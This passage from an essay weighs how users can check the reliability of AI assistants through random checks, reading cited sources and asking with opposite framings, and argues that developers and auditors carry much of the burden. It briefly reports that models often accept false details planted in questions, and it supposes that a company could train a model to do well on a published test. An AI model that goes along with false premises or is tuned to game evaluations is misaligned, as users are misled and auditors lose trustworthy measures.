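These figures apply only to the kind of question the user sampled. Thirty correct answers about football are little evidence that a source is accurate about medicine. A user who splits 30 checks equally among three subjects and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above about 26% on each.

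The checks also have to be random. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues checked answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear". This is an efficient way to find errors but a poor way to measure reliability. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and a user checks only the 10 answers that look odd, 4 of which are wrong. The user may conclude that the assistant is wrong 40% of the time, and will miss the 6 errors that looked plausible.

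Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. If 5% of answers are wrong and a three-minute check catches every error, a user spends an average of an hour checking for each error found. Checking is then worthwhile if a mistake would cause more than an hour's trouble. At an error rate of 14%, roughly what one audit found for questions about voting rules, the threshold falls to about 21 minutes. Most people who want to vote would presumably give up more time than that to avoid losing their vote.

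### Practical rules and the evidence for them

**Opening the cited source** is the rule here with the most direct experimental support. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links reduced agreement with wrong answers. The researchers randomly assigned the links, not the decision to open them, so the effect of reading the page is less certain. The user can check whether the page supports the specific claim and whether its publisher is in a position to know.

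A short extract from the source is often enough to judge an AI answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), passages from the source or an AI explanation helped people judge answers faster without making their judgements less accurate overall. For lists and summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the full document, though the difference may be due to chance. A summary can leave out something important even if the source supports every sentence in it, so it is safer to check it against the whole document.

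Users have reason to trust an AI source more on some types of question than on others, because audits have found large differences in accuracy between subjects, languages and products. Well-documented facts that rarely change deserve more trust than recent local news. Questions containing a half-remembered detail deserve particular caution, because models often accepted the false details that Suzgun and colleagues put into their questions. A user who is unsure of the month, for example, would do better to ask "when did the minister resign?" than "why did the minister resign in March?" No experiment reviewed here tested whether sorting questions this way leads to more accurate beliefs.

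**A user can guard against one-sided errors by checking welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones.** *The Fake News Effect* showed that people put too much trust in political messages that favour their party, but it did not test this remedy. To see why it might help, suppose an assistant gives a user 50 welcome answers and 50 unwelcome ones, with 10 errors in each group. If the user checks only the unwelcome answers, 10 errors remain, all favouring the user's side. If the user instead makes the same number of checks, 25 at random from each group, about 10 errors still remain, but they are split about evenly between the two sides. Two opponents who check only unwelcome answers will be left with opposite errors, and so will disagree more.

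**A user can ask the question again with the opposite framing.** For example, after asking why rent control fails, they can start a new conversation and ask why it works. If the assistant accepts both premises without qualification, its answer probably depends more on the wording than on the evidence. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions and found that they treated inconsistency as a sign of unreliability. But nobody has tested whether asking both ways improves people's judgement.

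Asking an assistant the same question under two framings is better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that it gives the same answer under both framings 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. A consistent answer then has an 84% chance of being right, only slightly above the original 80%. If the two answers differ, the first has a 40% chance of being right.

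**Trust on facts need not extend to contested values.** This rule rests on reasoning alone. Goldman defines expertise partly by how many true beliefs a person has in a field, and a record of correct answers makes sense only where people can agree on what counts as correct. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on facts, such as what happened to traffic and shops elsewhere, and partly on how much weight to give clean air, convenience and the freedom to drive. An assistant can supply the facts and the best arguments on each side, but its accuracy on the facts is no reason to adopt its priorities.

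### Whether users should carry the burden

One objection is that most people will not follow these rules. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verify an assistant's answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The 38% may be too high, because some of those users also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

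In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 38.9% of people said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. One of their most common ways of checking was to see what other internet users had said, which O'Neill would probably not count as evidence of trustworthiness.

Teaching people about chatbots may not make them check the answers more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that whether people checked depended mainly on their own habits. Those who understood chatbots better did not check more, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they read. Some participants checked one AI system's answer with another, which helps only to the extent that the two systems make different errors.

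A simple calculation also supports putting the burden on developers. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers and 10% are wrong. If users check one answer in ten at random and catch every error in those answers, 90,000 errors remain. If the developer halves the error rate, 50,000 remain without any checking by users. Users would have to check half of all the answers to achieve the same result.

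Ryser and colleagues argue that models cannot reliably indicate their own uncertainty, so they leave much of the responsibility with users. This gives developers too little responsibility, since Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that developers could show users more of a model's internal confidence. How a product displays uncertainty also affects what people check. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed one uncertainty score for the whole answer, people sensibly checked more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Scores for each step of the reasoning discouraged checking, and one participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

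Auditors can do the repeated testing that individuals cannot, but audits do not automatically help the public. O'Neill says audits should give institutions a reason to improve and give outsiders evidence they can use. She describes medical consent forms that patients cannot understand, and school league tables that are easy to read only because they treat marks in every subject as equivalent. A single accuracy score for an AI assistant would likewise treat all types of question as equivalent. O'Neill also warns that targets distort behaviour, as when schools choose easier exams to improve their results. An AI company could similarly train its model to do well on a published test. A more useful audit would put new questions to the version the public uses and report a separate error rate for each type of question.

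The objection is therefore right about most everyday errors, which developers and auditors can reduce with far less effort than users can. But a developer does not know which answer a particular person is about to act on, or how much a mistake would harm them. A voter can reasonably accept an assistant's answer about a film's release date and still check the registration deadline on the election office's website.
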